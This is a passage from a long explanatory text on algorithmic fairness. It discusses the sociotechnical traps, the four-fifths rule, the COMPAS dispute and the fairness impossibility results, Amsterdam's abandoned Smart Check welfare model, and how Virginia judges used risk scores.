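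The researchers also compared one national model with separate models for each state. With the adjustment, the state models were more accurate (80.2% against 79.2%) and still kept the racial gap below one percentage point. The gain in accuracy seems to come from local training in general rather than from correcting bias locally, since the state models were also about a point more accurate without the adjustment (82.8% against 81.7%).

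Portability is harder still for general-purpose chatbots, because they are not designed for one particular population. A developer of a lending model might remove information about gender, but someone drafting an email about a dispute at work may need it, and a doctor's assistant certainly does. Anthis and colleagues conclude that nobody can make such a model fair across all its uses, and recommend testing it separately in each important one. They base this conclusion on a review of existing definitions of fairness rather than a mathematical proof, and they allow that a new definition may avoid the difficulty.

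### The formalism trap

Putting fairness into software requires expressing it as mathematics. The *formalism trap* is to assume that the formula captures everything fairness means. Selbst and colleagues name three aspects of fairness that a formula tends to leave out. Fairness can depend on procedure, since an employer who fires someone for their race breaks the law, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. It depends on context, because people draw distinctions all the time and only some are wrongful. It is also open to dispute, so legislatures, courts and campaigners keep changing what counts as fair.

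The best example in the traps paper is partly a criticism of earlier work by two of its five authors, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule". They look more closely at an employer if it selects any race, sex or ethnic group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In 2015 Friedler and Venkatasubramanian helped turn this rule into a formula that divides one group's selection rate by another's. A result of 0.8 or less counts as "disparate impact".

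Disparate impact is also an American legal doctrine that sets out a procedure. The plaintiff first shows a disparity. The employer can then defend the test as related to the job and necessary for the business, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, add that the four-fifths ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for the first step, since courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Courts must also decide whom to compare. If women say that a fire brigade in Brooklyn hires too few of them, the comparison could be with the women of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and cases have failed because the chosen population was too broad.

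The formula also differs from the rule in smaller ways. The regulators compare each group with whichever group does best, while the formula compares a minority with the majority, even where a minority does best. The formula's result also changes if one counts rejections instead of acceptances. An employer that accepts 90% of one group and 95% of another has a ratio of 0.95, which looks fine, but it rejects the first group twice as often. Watkins and colleagues found the formula built into popular fairness software, where a user may mistake it for a legal test.

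The ratio still works reasonably well as a reason to investigate, which is how the regulators use it, but it is a mistake to treat it as conclusive.

Mathematics also provides no way to choose between fairness formulas, and the choice matters because several of them usually cannot hold at once. Selbst and colleagues base the choice on the setting. In hiring, they would worry most about good candidates whom a CV screen rejects outright, and in criminal justice about false positives, which keep people in jail unnecessarily.

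Selbst and colleagues draw a remedy from Pinch and Bijker, whose work on the bicycle came up earlier. When a technology is new, different groups see different problems for it to solve, and the argument ends when the groups with influence consider the problem solved. Pinch and Bijker call this "closure". Sometimes people reach it only by redefining the problem. Selbst and colleagues fear that computer scientists will do this with fairness by agreeing on a definition that a computer can calculate. They want to keep the question open until other people, especially those the tools are used to judge, have had more influence on the answer. In a courtroom, this might include giving defence lawyers a formal way to challenge a score.

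They do not fully resolve the tension between keeping standards open to revision and applying them. Courts and employers have to decide cases now, and a standard that anyone can reopen at any time does not protect people very well. They suggest that developers make their value judgements visible so that others can revise them later, which is probably the most that a working system can manage.

### The ripple effect trap

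The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a new tool can change the way people around it behave and what they care about. Judges may defer to a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence on their work. They may also use it differently once the novelty has worn off. The score can also alter what a court is trying to do. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven traditional purposes of punishment, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. The score serves mainly one of them, confining dangerous people. Judges who see a number for that purpose and none for the others may come to give that purpose more weight.

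Nobody can foresee every such change, but sociologists have recorded some common patterns. Groups often use a new technology to strengthen their existing claims to power, which the computer scientist Rob Kling called "reinforcement politics". Steve Barley watched two hospitals introduce CT scanners and found that radiologists and technicians, who were already rivals, fought over who should run the machine and interpret its images. People also change their behaviour when they know someone is measuring it. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, relied partly on a questionnaire with items such as how many of the defendant's friends had been arrested, and a defendant who wanted a lower risk score might not answer that honestly. Finally, new people can take over a tool and use it for a different purpose. A county might adopt a risk score to jail fewer people, then use the same score to jail more after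 an election.

Sometimes the change makes the original measure of fairness irrelevant. Search engine researchers have asked whether websites get a fair share of visitors. Anthis and colleagues point out that a chatbot asked how to roast coffee beans may answer from those websites without sending anyone to them. The sites then get equal exposure because none of them gets any visitors.

Ripple effects can also be helpful. *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024) describes how nurses using Duke's Sepsis Watch tool developed a habit of reading a patient's full chart before telephoning the doctor, so that they could answer questions. The designers had not planned this, but could learn from it. This example supports the 2019 paper's advice to run pilot studies. Designers can use the sociological patterns to decide what to look out for, but not to predict whether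 the judges in a given county will defer to a score or ignore it.

### The solutionism trap

The last error, which Selbst and colleagues call the *solutionism trap*, is to overlook the possibility that the best answer involves no new technology. Researchers who start from a model and work outwards can add judges, courts and police to their analysis, but they will never ask whether to build the model at all. Selbst and colleagues think building is likely to be wrong when people disagree about what fairness requires, or when their views are changing, because any model would fix a temporary answer in place. They think the same when the setting is too complicated to model or depends on things nobody can measure.

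"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" recommends that designers first ask whether to build a system at all. They should go through the traps in reverse order, from solutionism to framing, and stop if the answer at any stage is bad enough. If a county wants to jail fewer people before trial, it should compare a risk tool with what its judges already do, and with policies that would make the tool unnecessary, such as releasing most people charged with non-violent crimes. Designers should continue only if the tool still looks best or the law requires one. They should then ask how judges will react to it and whether its assumptions fit the local court.

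This is sensible advice for anyone who has not yet built anything, but part of the argument for it is weak. Selbst and colleagues claim that when information is limited, an approximate model is as likely to make things worse as better. They give no evidence for this, and it cannot be true everywhere. Changing the hospital software's label removed most of the measured bias, although nobody had fully modelled the health system around it. Leaving things as they are also harms people, and the same paper describes the unaided judgements of probation officers and judges as "inherently riddled with potential for bias".

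### How much context is enough

Each widening of the frame gives a reason for another. The judge's decisions depend on what prosecutors charge, the charges depend on arrests, and the arrests depend on where police patrol. Selbst and colleagues admit that designing for everything is impossible and that including the whole network would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They propose drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element, such as an organisation, a regulation or a human action, and stating which elements a claim of fairness covers.

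Stating the boundary is clearly useful because it gives outsiders a claim they can investigate, such as "detention decisions were fair when the judges in this county used our scores last year", whereas "our scores are fair" is hard to check. But the rule of one social element is too weak. In the hospital case, the obvious element to add would have been the doctors, who decided about patients with middling scores. An auditor could have satisfied the rule by including them and still missed the fault, which was unequal spending before the software scored anyone.

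Other writers have called for a broader frame. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) applies the framing trap to studies that treat fairness as a trade-off with accuracy, and argues that a suitable frame must include both past injustice and future effects. That advice would have helped the hospital's auditor. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) sets the most demanding standard, under which a solution succeeds only if the entire sociotechnical system generates fewer biases. This seems hard to test without a rule for where the system ends.

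The pretrial example suggests a better rule. Selbst and colleagues tell designers to identify the decision that has to be fair, which here is the choice to detain or release, not the rating of dangerousness. An auditor can start from that decision and ask whether a realistic difference in each thing that influences it would change the conclusion. The judge's habits belong inside the boundary because, in the table above, they turned a gap of 2 points into one of nearly 11. The gap in medical spending belongs inside for the same reason. This rule gives auditors a reason to stop widening the boundary, though applying it takes local knowledge and two auditors may disagree about what is realistic.

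The boundary also affects who gets the blame. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar illustrate this with a coffee machine. If the manufacturer specifies filtered water, bad coffee made from tap water is the customer's fault, but if the instructions just call for water, the customer can blame the machine. Designers usually make such choices for efficiency or profit, without thinking about the law. Similarly, a company that sells risk scores rather than detention decisions treats the judge's behaviour as someone else's responsibility. Selbst et al. advise courts to examine such boundaries and decide for themselves who is responsible.

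### What reuse is worth

If fairness depends so much on the setting, developers might have to build every tool from scratch. They would then lose the benefits of shared software libraries, which save work and let them rely on code that many other people have tested. A small county is unlikely to have the money for its own risk tool, or enough cases to train one well.

Developers can avoid the traps and still share code. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar compare face recognition at an amusement park, a bank and a border checkpoint. The park's system has to cope with face paint and silly hats. The bank can insist on a very close match, because a customer who fails can type in a PIN. The border officer can check the traveller's boarding pass. All three could run on the same software, but a developer can't conclude from a good test result at one that the system will work well or fairly at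 the others.

The same applies to the standards that auditors use, as Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) show in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*. Their audit compares pairs of similar people and measures the extent to which the worse outcome goes to the person whose area has more members of a protected group. Even a fair system produces some of this pattern by chance, and how much depends on the city's geography. In simulated cities where they knew which systems were fair, they set the audit to wrongly flag 5% of the fair ones. It flagged up to 21.0% with a threshold borrowed from another population, but between 3.4% and 6.2% when they recalculated the threshold for each population.

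Recalculating lowered the share of unfair systems that the audit caught from 27.4% to 22.4%, and the audit had already been missing most of them. Jafta and colleagues recommend that regulators standardise the procedure rather than the number. Their procedure also requires someone to declare in advance which regional differences are legitimate. A flood insurer may reasonably charge more in a wet valley, but Jafta and colleagues think a lender should not score people lower for living in a poor neighbourhood. A local authority would still have to make these judgements, because the data cannot settle them.

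### Whether engineers have listened

Other researchers often cite the five traps, though citing them doesn't necessarily mean changing one's methods. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), a survey of the subject, repeats them and advises thinking about where technical solutions belong before applying any.

*Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 studies from the human sciences, such as law, sociology and communication. All 45 engineering reviews defined fairness as an absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results. Of these, 19 treated fairness as a formal property of the software, and 19 also mentioned a fair process. Of the 25 human-science studies, 23 treated fairness as shaped by history and power.

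The engineering reviews and the human sciences studies differ even more in the remedies they discuss. Of the engineering reviews, 39 discussed changing the model or algorithm and 33 discussed changing the data. Only 13 mentioned keeping people involved in the system's development or use, and 9 mentioned institutional or ethical frameworks. The "disparate impact" measure that Watkins and colleagues criticised appears in 11 of the reviews. In the human sciences, the most common proposal was to bring more perspectives into design (16 of 25 studies), and 7 studies argued for refusing to build some technologies at all, a conclusion that the concept of the solutionism trap allows for.

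Engineers seem to know about the problem. The challenge they raise most often in their reviews is that fairness depends on context. They mostly recommend technical methods anyway, perhaps because those are the methods they have. One review that Valença and de Souza Santos quote argues that researchers must define society's vague notions of fairness mathematically because algorithms "speak mathematics". The wording is very close to a sentence that Selbst and colleagues used to introduce the formalism trap in the 2019 paper, so the review may have taken their description of a mistake and used it as an argument for making that mistake.

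The comparison probably exaggerates how much the fields differ. Valença and de Souza Santos included human-science studies only if they examined the social effects of algorithms or criticised engineers' approaches, so it is no surprise that 20 of the 25 complained that engineers overlook social complexity. They read only reviews of the engineering research, which tend to lag behind new work, and they have yet to study what working software developers do. The engineering figures are still good evidence that, six years after the traps paper, most of the field's own reviews presented changes to the model and its data as the remedy for unfairness.

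## Mathematical fairness criteria, tested in Amsterdam

A *fairness criterion* is a mathematical condition on a model's outputs across groups, such as equal false positive rates. Researchers have proposed dozens of them, and most sound reasonable on their own. In 2016, an argument over COMPAS, the American risk tool mentioned in the previous section, drew wide attention to how a model can satisfy one criterion and badly fail another. Researchers then proved that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. A few years later, Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. The city ran into the same conflict, along with several problems unrelated to the proof.

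### The COMPAS dispute

The news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low-risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was correct at about the same rate for both groups. Other researchers defended the tool as *calibrated*, meaning that people with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

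ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, while Northpointe in effect compared false discovery rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the county's data and confirmed both findings. In these data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova proved that when reoffending rates differ between groups, a tool that satisfies Northpointe's criterion cannot also satisfy ProPublica's.

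Differences in criminal record did not fully explain the racial gap in wrong ratings. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. They were still 1.7 times higher after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

### Why the criteria conflict

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, so the model makes TPR × *p* × *N* correct flags. It also makes FPR × (1 − *p*) × *N* wrong ones, where FPR is the false positive rate. A false discovery rate of FDR means that there are FDR/(1 − FDR) wrong flags for every correct one. Therefore

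FPR × (1 − *p*) / (TPR × *p*) = FDR / (1 − FDR),

and rearranging gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

The CV tool from earlier had a base rate of 30%, a false discovery rate of 40% and a true positive rate of 70%. The formula gives 30/70 × 40/60 × 70% = 20%, which matches the table.

When two groups have different base rates, the first factor, *p*/(1 − *p*), is larger for the group with the higher base rate. If the false discovery rate and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, that group's false positive rate has to be higher. A developer can in principle equalise any two of the three rates, but the third will then differ. The only exceptions are a tool that never flags anyone wrongly and one that never flags anyone correctly.

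If COMPAS kept its false discovery rates equal and also equalised its false positive rates, it would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. Allowing the false discovery rates to differ by a few percentage points makes the other errors much easier to balance, and Chouldechova thinks this may often be the better choice.

Unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a court gives defendants rated high-risk the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the racial gap in average sentence is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two sentences. If the sentences differ by 12 months and the false positive rates by 20 percentage points, the gap in average sentence is 2.4 months.

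Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone sets a threshold. Their first condition is that the scores are calibrated in each group, so that among people with a score of 30%, three in ten have the outcome. The second is that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

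The reasoning is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of everyone else. Then

*p* = *yp* + *x*(1 − *p*), and so *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* is 0 and *y* is 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if the base rates are close or the predictions are nearly perfect. Their theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a judge's or caseworker's estimates, so replacing the model with a person does not avoid the problem.

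These results do not show whether the labels are accurate. Police in the United States solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the year that Chouldechova cites, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably had. If the police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the recorded base rates will differ even if both groups reoffend at the same rate.

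### How Amsterdam built its model

Dutch officials had good reason to worry about fairness. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

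Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to a city adviser's figures, more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to replace the caseworker in deciding which applications to investigate, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

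The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that might stand in for ethnicity, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether staff had judged the case "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* adds that the training data differed greatly from the population the model would screen. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

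The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. Its members argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables they had objected to, including age, and continued.

### The first test

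The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. For the CV tool, this would be 28 out of 200, or 14%. Officials reasoned that needless investigations hurt people and that every group should bear an equal part of the burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it mainly measured efficiency. The false positive share was also practical, because staff can calculate it by checking only the flagged cases, which they can't do for the false positive rate.

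In May 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were right. The model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch citizens 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It had also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do before adopting a model, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

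Outsiders rarely get to examine a government's model in detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that comparatively few systems in public use have been independently evaluated. Amsterdam, unusually, ran tests written by Lighthouse Reports on the city's own records and shared the totals. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the others.

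| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Implied base rate | 47% | 60% |
| Implied true positive rate | 44% | 59% |

Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants who were not investigation-worthy. Those who were not investigation-worthy were therefore 53% of the Dutch group (13.70 ÷ 25.86), so the base rate, the share who were investigation-worthy, was 47%. Base rates this high suggest the figures come from the training records, although the gap in false positive share matches the 30% the city found in its first test.

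The model appears biased against non-Dutch applicants on the measures in the first three rows. The false discovery rate suggests a smaller bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were wrong more often. ProPublica and Northpointe's dispute also arose from using different fairness measures.

In the formula, the factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. This difference in base rates alone would make the non-Dutch false positive rate 1.67 times as high as the Dutch rate, and the actual ratio is 1.70. The other two factors nearly cancel out. The model caught a larger share of the non-Dutch cases that warranted investigation, which raises the non-Dutch false positive rate, but its flags on non-Dutch applicants were also right more often, which lowers it.

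This arithmetic does not make the gap fair, because the base rates depend on staff's judgements. If staff were wrong about one in five of the non-Dutch cases they labelled as worth investigating, the true base rate for non-Dutch applicants would be about 48%, almost the same as for Dutch applicants. The theorem would then not prevent the two groups from being treated alike. Nobody could tell from the model's outputs whether staff had made such mistakes.

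Meeting the city's own criterion would also leave the groups with unequal false positive rates, because the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by 1 − *p*, and *p* differs between the groups. If the model had met the criterion fully and wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the base rates in the table would give a false positive rate of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would still face a higher risk of a needless investigation.

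### The correction and the pilot

The city corrected the model by *reweighting*, which makes some training cases count more than others. Investigation-worthy cases counted less when the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more when the applicant had a Western one. The city did the reverse for cases that were not investigation-worthy.

Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western cases investigation-worthy. If each of those 60 counts as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 as about 1.19, the weighted non-Western base rate falls to 52.5%. Weights of about 1.17 for the 45 Western cases and 0.86 for the other 55 raise the Western base rate to the same level. The model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of trouble.

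The reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal on the existing data, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages for migrants and non-migrants could still hide unfairness to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

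In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The pilot began in April according to the city's records, but in June according to Lighthouse Reports. The disparities were now reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating.

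Openresearch.amsterdam published a more positive account of the project. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' less favorable account of the model's performance is easier to check because Lighthouse published its data. But according to Lighthouse, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly.

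The evidence on bias may fairly be described as "inconclusive". Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The rate for women would be 22% higher, but the model would have wrongly flagged only 80 men and 98 women, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the same relative difference came from a larger number of wrong flags, chance would be a less likely explanation.

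Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed with the decision on 17 April 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to the fall of 2024, but this conflicts with the city's account and with the organisation's own technical report, which gives November 2023. The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The team had wanted about another year for testing.

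The city went back to its caseworkers, whom it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thought the city had avoided this uncomfortable fact. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. The council opposed the pilot partly because a computer system might discriminate too. Van der Vliet also wished the city had concentrated on more pressing problems, such as benefits that did not keep up with the cost of living.

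### What the theorem explains

The incompatibility theorem accounts for the first model's opposite results on different criteria, and it makes the wider gap in false discovery rates after reweighting unsurprising. But the theorem only relates different measures of the same people at the same time, so it cannot explain why the disparities reversed between the tests and the pilot.

The threshold probably explains most of the unnecessary investigations. Amsterdam's first model caught roughly half of the investigation-worthy cases and wrongly flagged roughly 30% of the others. At those rates, it would make 250 correct flags and 150 wrong ones in 1,000 cases like the training data, where half were investigation-worthy. If only 7% of new applicants are investigation-worthy, it would make 35 correct flags and 279 wrong ones per 1,000. A higher threshold would have reduced the wrong flags, but the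 model would also have missed more real cases. Lighthouse Reports considers this problem easy to fix. However, a threshold that was too low for everyone does not explain why the bias changed direction.

Changes in the data could explain part of the reversal. Equality in the false positive share is especially fragile, because the share depends on the base rate even when a model's error rates stay the same. The model that wrongly flags 15% of each group has false positive rates of 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. If the base rate falls to 7% in both groups, it will wrongly flag 26% and 35% of them, respectively. Asiaee and Aryan's theorem, described in the previous section, applies to equal error rates under such a change but not to the city's criterion.

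In the pilot, though, the disparity moved against *Dutch* applicants, which a fall in base rates cannot fully explain. New applicants may also have differed from the people in past investigations in other ways, so that facts once associated with cases worth investigating no longer were. The weights that balanced the old records would then have overcorrected. The published evidence does not show whether this happened.

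The labels may also have contributed. A flag counted as "wrong" if staff decided the application did not need investigating. If they were quicker to clear women and Dutch nationals, both the caseworkers and the pilot model would appear to flag those groups wrongly more often, which is what the city found. However, staff also judged the flags in the first test, where the disparities went the other way. To separate faulty predictions from uneven judgements, the city could have had two people assess each case without seeing the applicant's name, sex or nationality.

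Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorem by claiming that if base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". The theorem proves only that the gaps cannot all be *zero*. They can all shrink together, as they might if the city had better information about applicants. Suppose a new model keeps the same base rates but flags 50% of the Dutch cases that warrant investigation and 59% of the non-Dutch ones, with false positive rates of 24% and 38%.

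| Improved model (invented) | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Gap in points | Gap in the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 36.2% | 50.5% | 14.3 | 18.5 |
| False positive share | 12.7% | 15.3% | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| False positive rate | 24.0% | 38.0% | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| False discovery rate | 35.1% | 30.3% | 4.8 | 6.3 |

Every gap is smaller, and the model makes fewer mistakes about both groups. Trade-offs are more likely when a developer redistributes flags between groups without improving the predictions. In Amsterdam, flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags on Dutch applicants. A stricter threshold for flagging non-Dutch applicants would usually make those flags right even more often, which widens the gap in false discovery rates. The city's trade-off therefore came from the particular correction it made and was not mathematically inevitable.

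### Looking beyond the formulas

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that the theorem seems so restrictive because researchers define the problem too narrowly. What he calls *formal* fairness compares how people fare at a single decision, while *substantive* fairness also considers the social inequalities that lead to the decision and the harm that follows from it. The criteria conflict because groups have different base rates, and the conflict matters because a bad score has serious consequences. Green therefore proposes reducing the inequalities that produce different base rates and changing the decision so that less depends on it.

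In Amsterdam, a reform of the second kind might have an official phone the applicant about a missing document before anyone demands bank statements or visits their home. An unequal rate of wrong flags would then do much less damage. De Zwart suggested using the same technology to look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake would then usually mean offering someone unnecessary help.

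These reforms make the conflict between criteria less harmful but do not remove it. As long as the city investigates only some applicants, it will make mistakes, and the theorem will apply to them. Green's approach also does not settle which errors the city should equalise in the meantime. It is more useful earlier, when officials decide what a flag should lead to, because they have more control over that than over the base rates.

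In 2021, the philosopher Brian Hedden argued instead that most statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness, so it does not matter much that they conflict. He imagined an obviously fair predictor and showed that it fails these criteria. Each person has a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads, and the predictor predicts heads for any coin marked above 50%, regardless of which of two rooms the person is in.

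Suppose ten people in the first room hold coins with an 80% chance of heads and ten hold coins with a 20% chance. In the second room, ten hold coins with a 60% chance and ten hold coins with a 40% chance. The predictor predicts heads for the ten people in each room whose coins are more likely to land heads. On average, two of these predictions are wrong in the first room and four in the second. About half of the coins in each room land tails, so the false positive rates are about 20% and 40%. The false discovery rates are the same. Yet nobody in the second room has been treated unfairly, because the predictor used the best possible information about every coin. Its scores are also calibrated, and calibration is the only criterion Hedden thought might be necessary for fairness.

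Hedden's example goes further than the incompatibility theorem. The rooms have equal base rates, but their error rates still differ because one room's coins are harder to predict. If Hedden is right, neither ProPublica's figures on COMPAS nor Amsterdam's on Smart Check proved by themselves that the system was unfair.

In a reply, *People are not coins* (2022), Eleonora Viganò and three co-authors accept that the predictor is fair but deny that the lesson applies to most real models. The predictor has information about each individual coin, whereas a welfare model bases its prediction about an applicant on what happened to *other* people who resemble them in some respects. They think this difference matters morally, and that criteria unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people.

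Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, responded in 2022 with an additional criterion called "base rate tracking". It requires the gap between two groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. A model that exaggerates a real difference between groups would fail this test.

Hedden's argument shows that unequal error rates are not conclusive proof of unfairness. It applies less well to Amsterdam, because the marks on his coins are correct by definition, while the city's labels depended on staff's judgement and it had no independent way to check them. A large gap in error rates was still a good reason to investigate how the city had collected its data, labelled its cases and chosen its variables.

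In 2026 Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, wrote a report on whether fairness methods match the legal idea of discrimination. She wrote it for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which applies Dutch equality law, and the university's magazine, Cursor, summarised it in *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. Weerts found some overlap, but concluded that the methods cannot establish or prevent discrimination on their own. If a hiring model selects more men than women, the methods can measure the difference, but they cannot determine whether the employer has a good reason for it, which population to compare the applicants with, or what happens to the rejected women. The traps paper made a similar point about formalism.

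Weerts also criticises making a model as accurate as possible while requiring equal results. She says there are "a billion ways" to meet such a requirement, and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. In the first Amsterdam model, the false positive shares were 13.70% for Dutch applicants and 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants. The city could have made them equal by wrongly flagging fewer non-Dutch people or by wrongly flagging more Dutch people, though the second would have helped nobody.

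Amnesty International thinks that the Dutch government's record may be reason enough to stop using fraud-detection algorithms. Weerts agrees to an extent, but she believes that careful work could succeed in some cases. The Institute advises organisations to include at least a lawyer, a data scientist and a subject expert in the team that analyses a system. Weerts doubts whether all this is worth the money and suggests that preventing fraud might be more efficient than detecting it.

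Amsterdam estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check and another €35,000 on consultants. If the model had delivered the projected savings of €2.4 million a year, the city would have recovered this money in about three months, so the spending was a reasonable financial risk. But the projection assumed that the model would find errors better than caseworkers did, and the pilot produced little evidence that it did.

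## What happens between a prediction and a decision

A fairness criterion describes a model's outputs, but in most of the systems discussed so far, a person reads the output and decides what to do. The four judges in the framing trap example were invented, but researchers have studied real judges, social workers and people screening job applications. Some of these people reduced the effect of the model's bias, while others passed it on or added to it.

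### Virginia's judges

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the state wanted its courts to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and it asked a new sentencing commission to identify the safest quarter with a risk score. Courts across the state began using the score in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. The score came from a simple checklist. For example, being under 30 added 13 points, while having been locked up five or more times as an adult added only 9. If a defendant scored below a cut-off, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing forms recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation, but the judge could ignore the recommendation.

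Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared defendants just above and just below the cut-off, who were much alike except that only those below it got the recommendation. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer, so the recommendation clearly had some influence. They then compared sentencing before and after July 2002, using defendants who were not eligible for a score to account for other changes over that period. Among eligible defendants, neither the incarceration rate nor the average sentence changed. Judges must have become harsher towards people who missed the recommendation by about as much as they became more lenient towards people who got it. There was also no robust sign that reoffending fell, and the main estimate was a rise of about one percentage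 point in new felony convictions within three years.

Judges followed the recommendation for a lighter punishment in only 44% of cases. "I also don't go to psychics," one of them told interviewers. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to show leniency to defendants under 23 than to older ones with the same score and recommended sentence. The tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score. The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), also reports a drawback of the judges' discretion, which is that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration.

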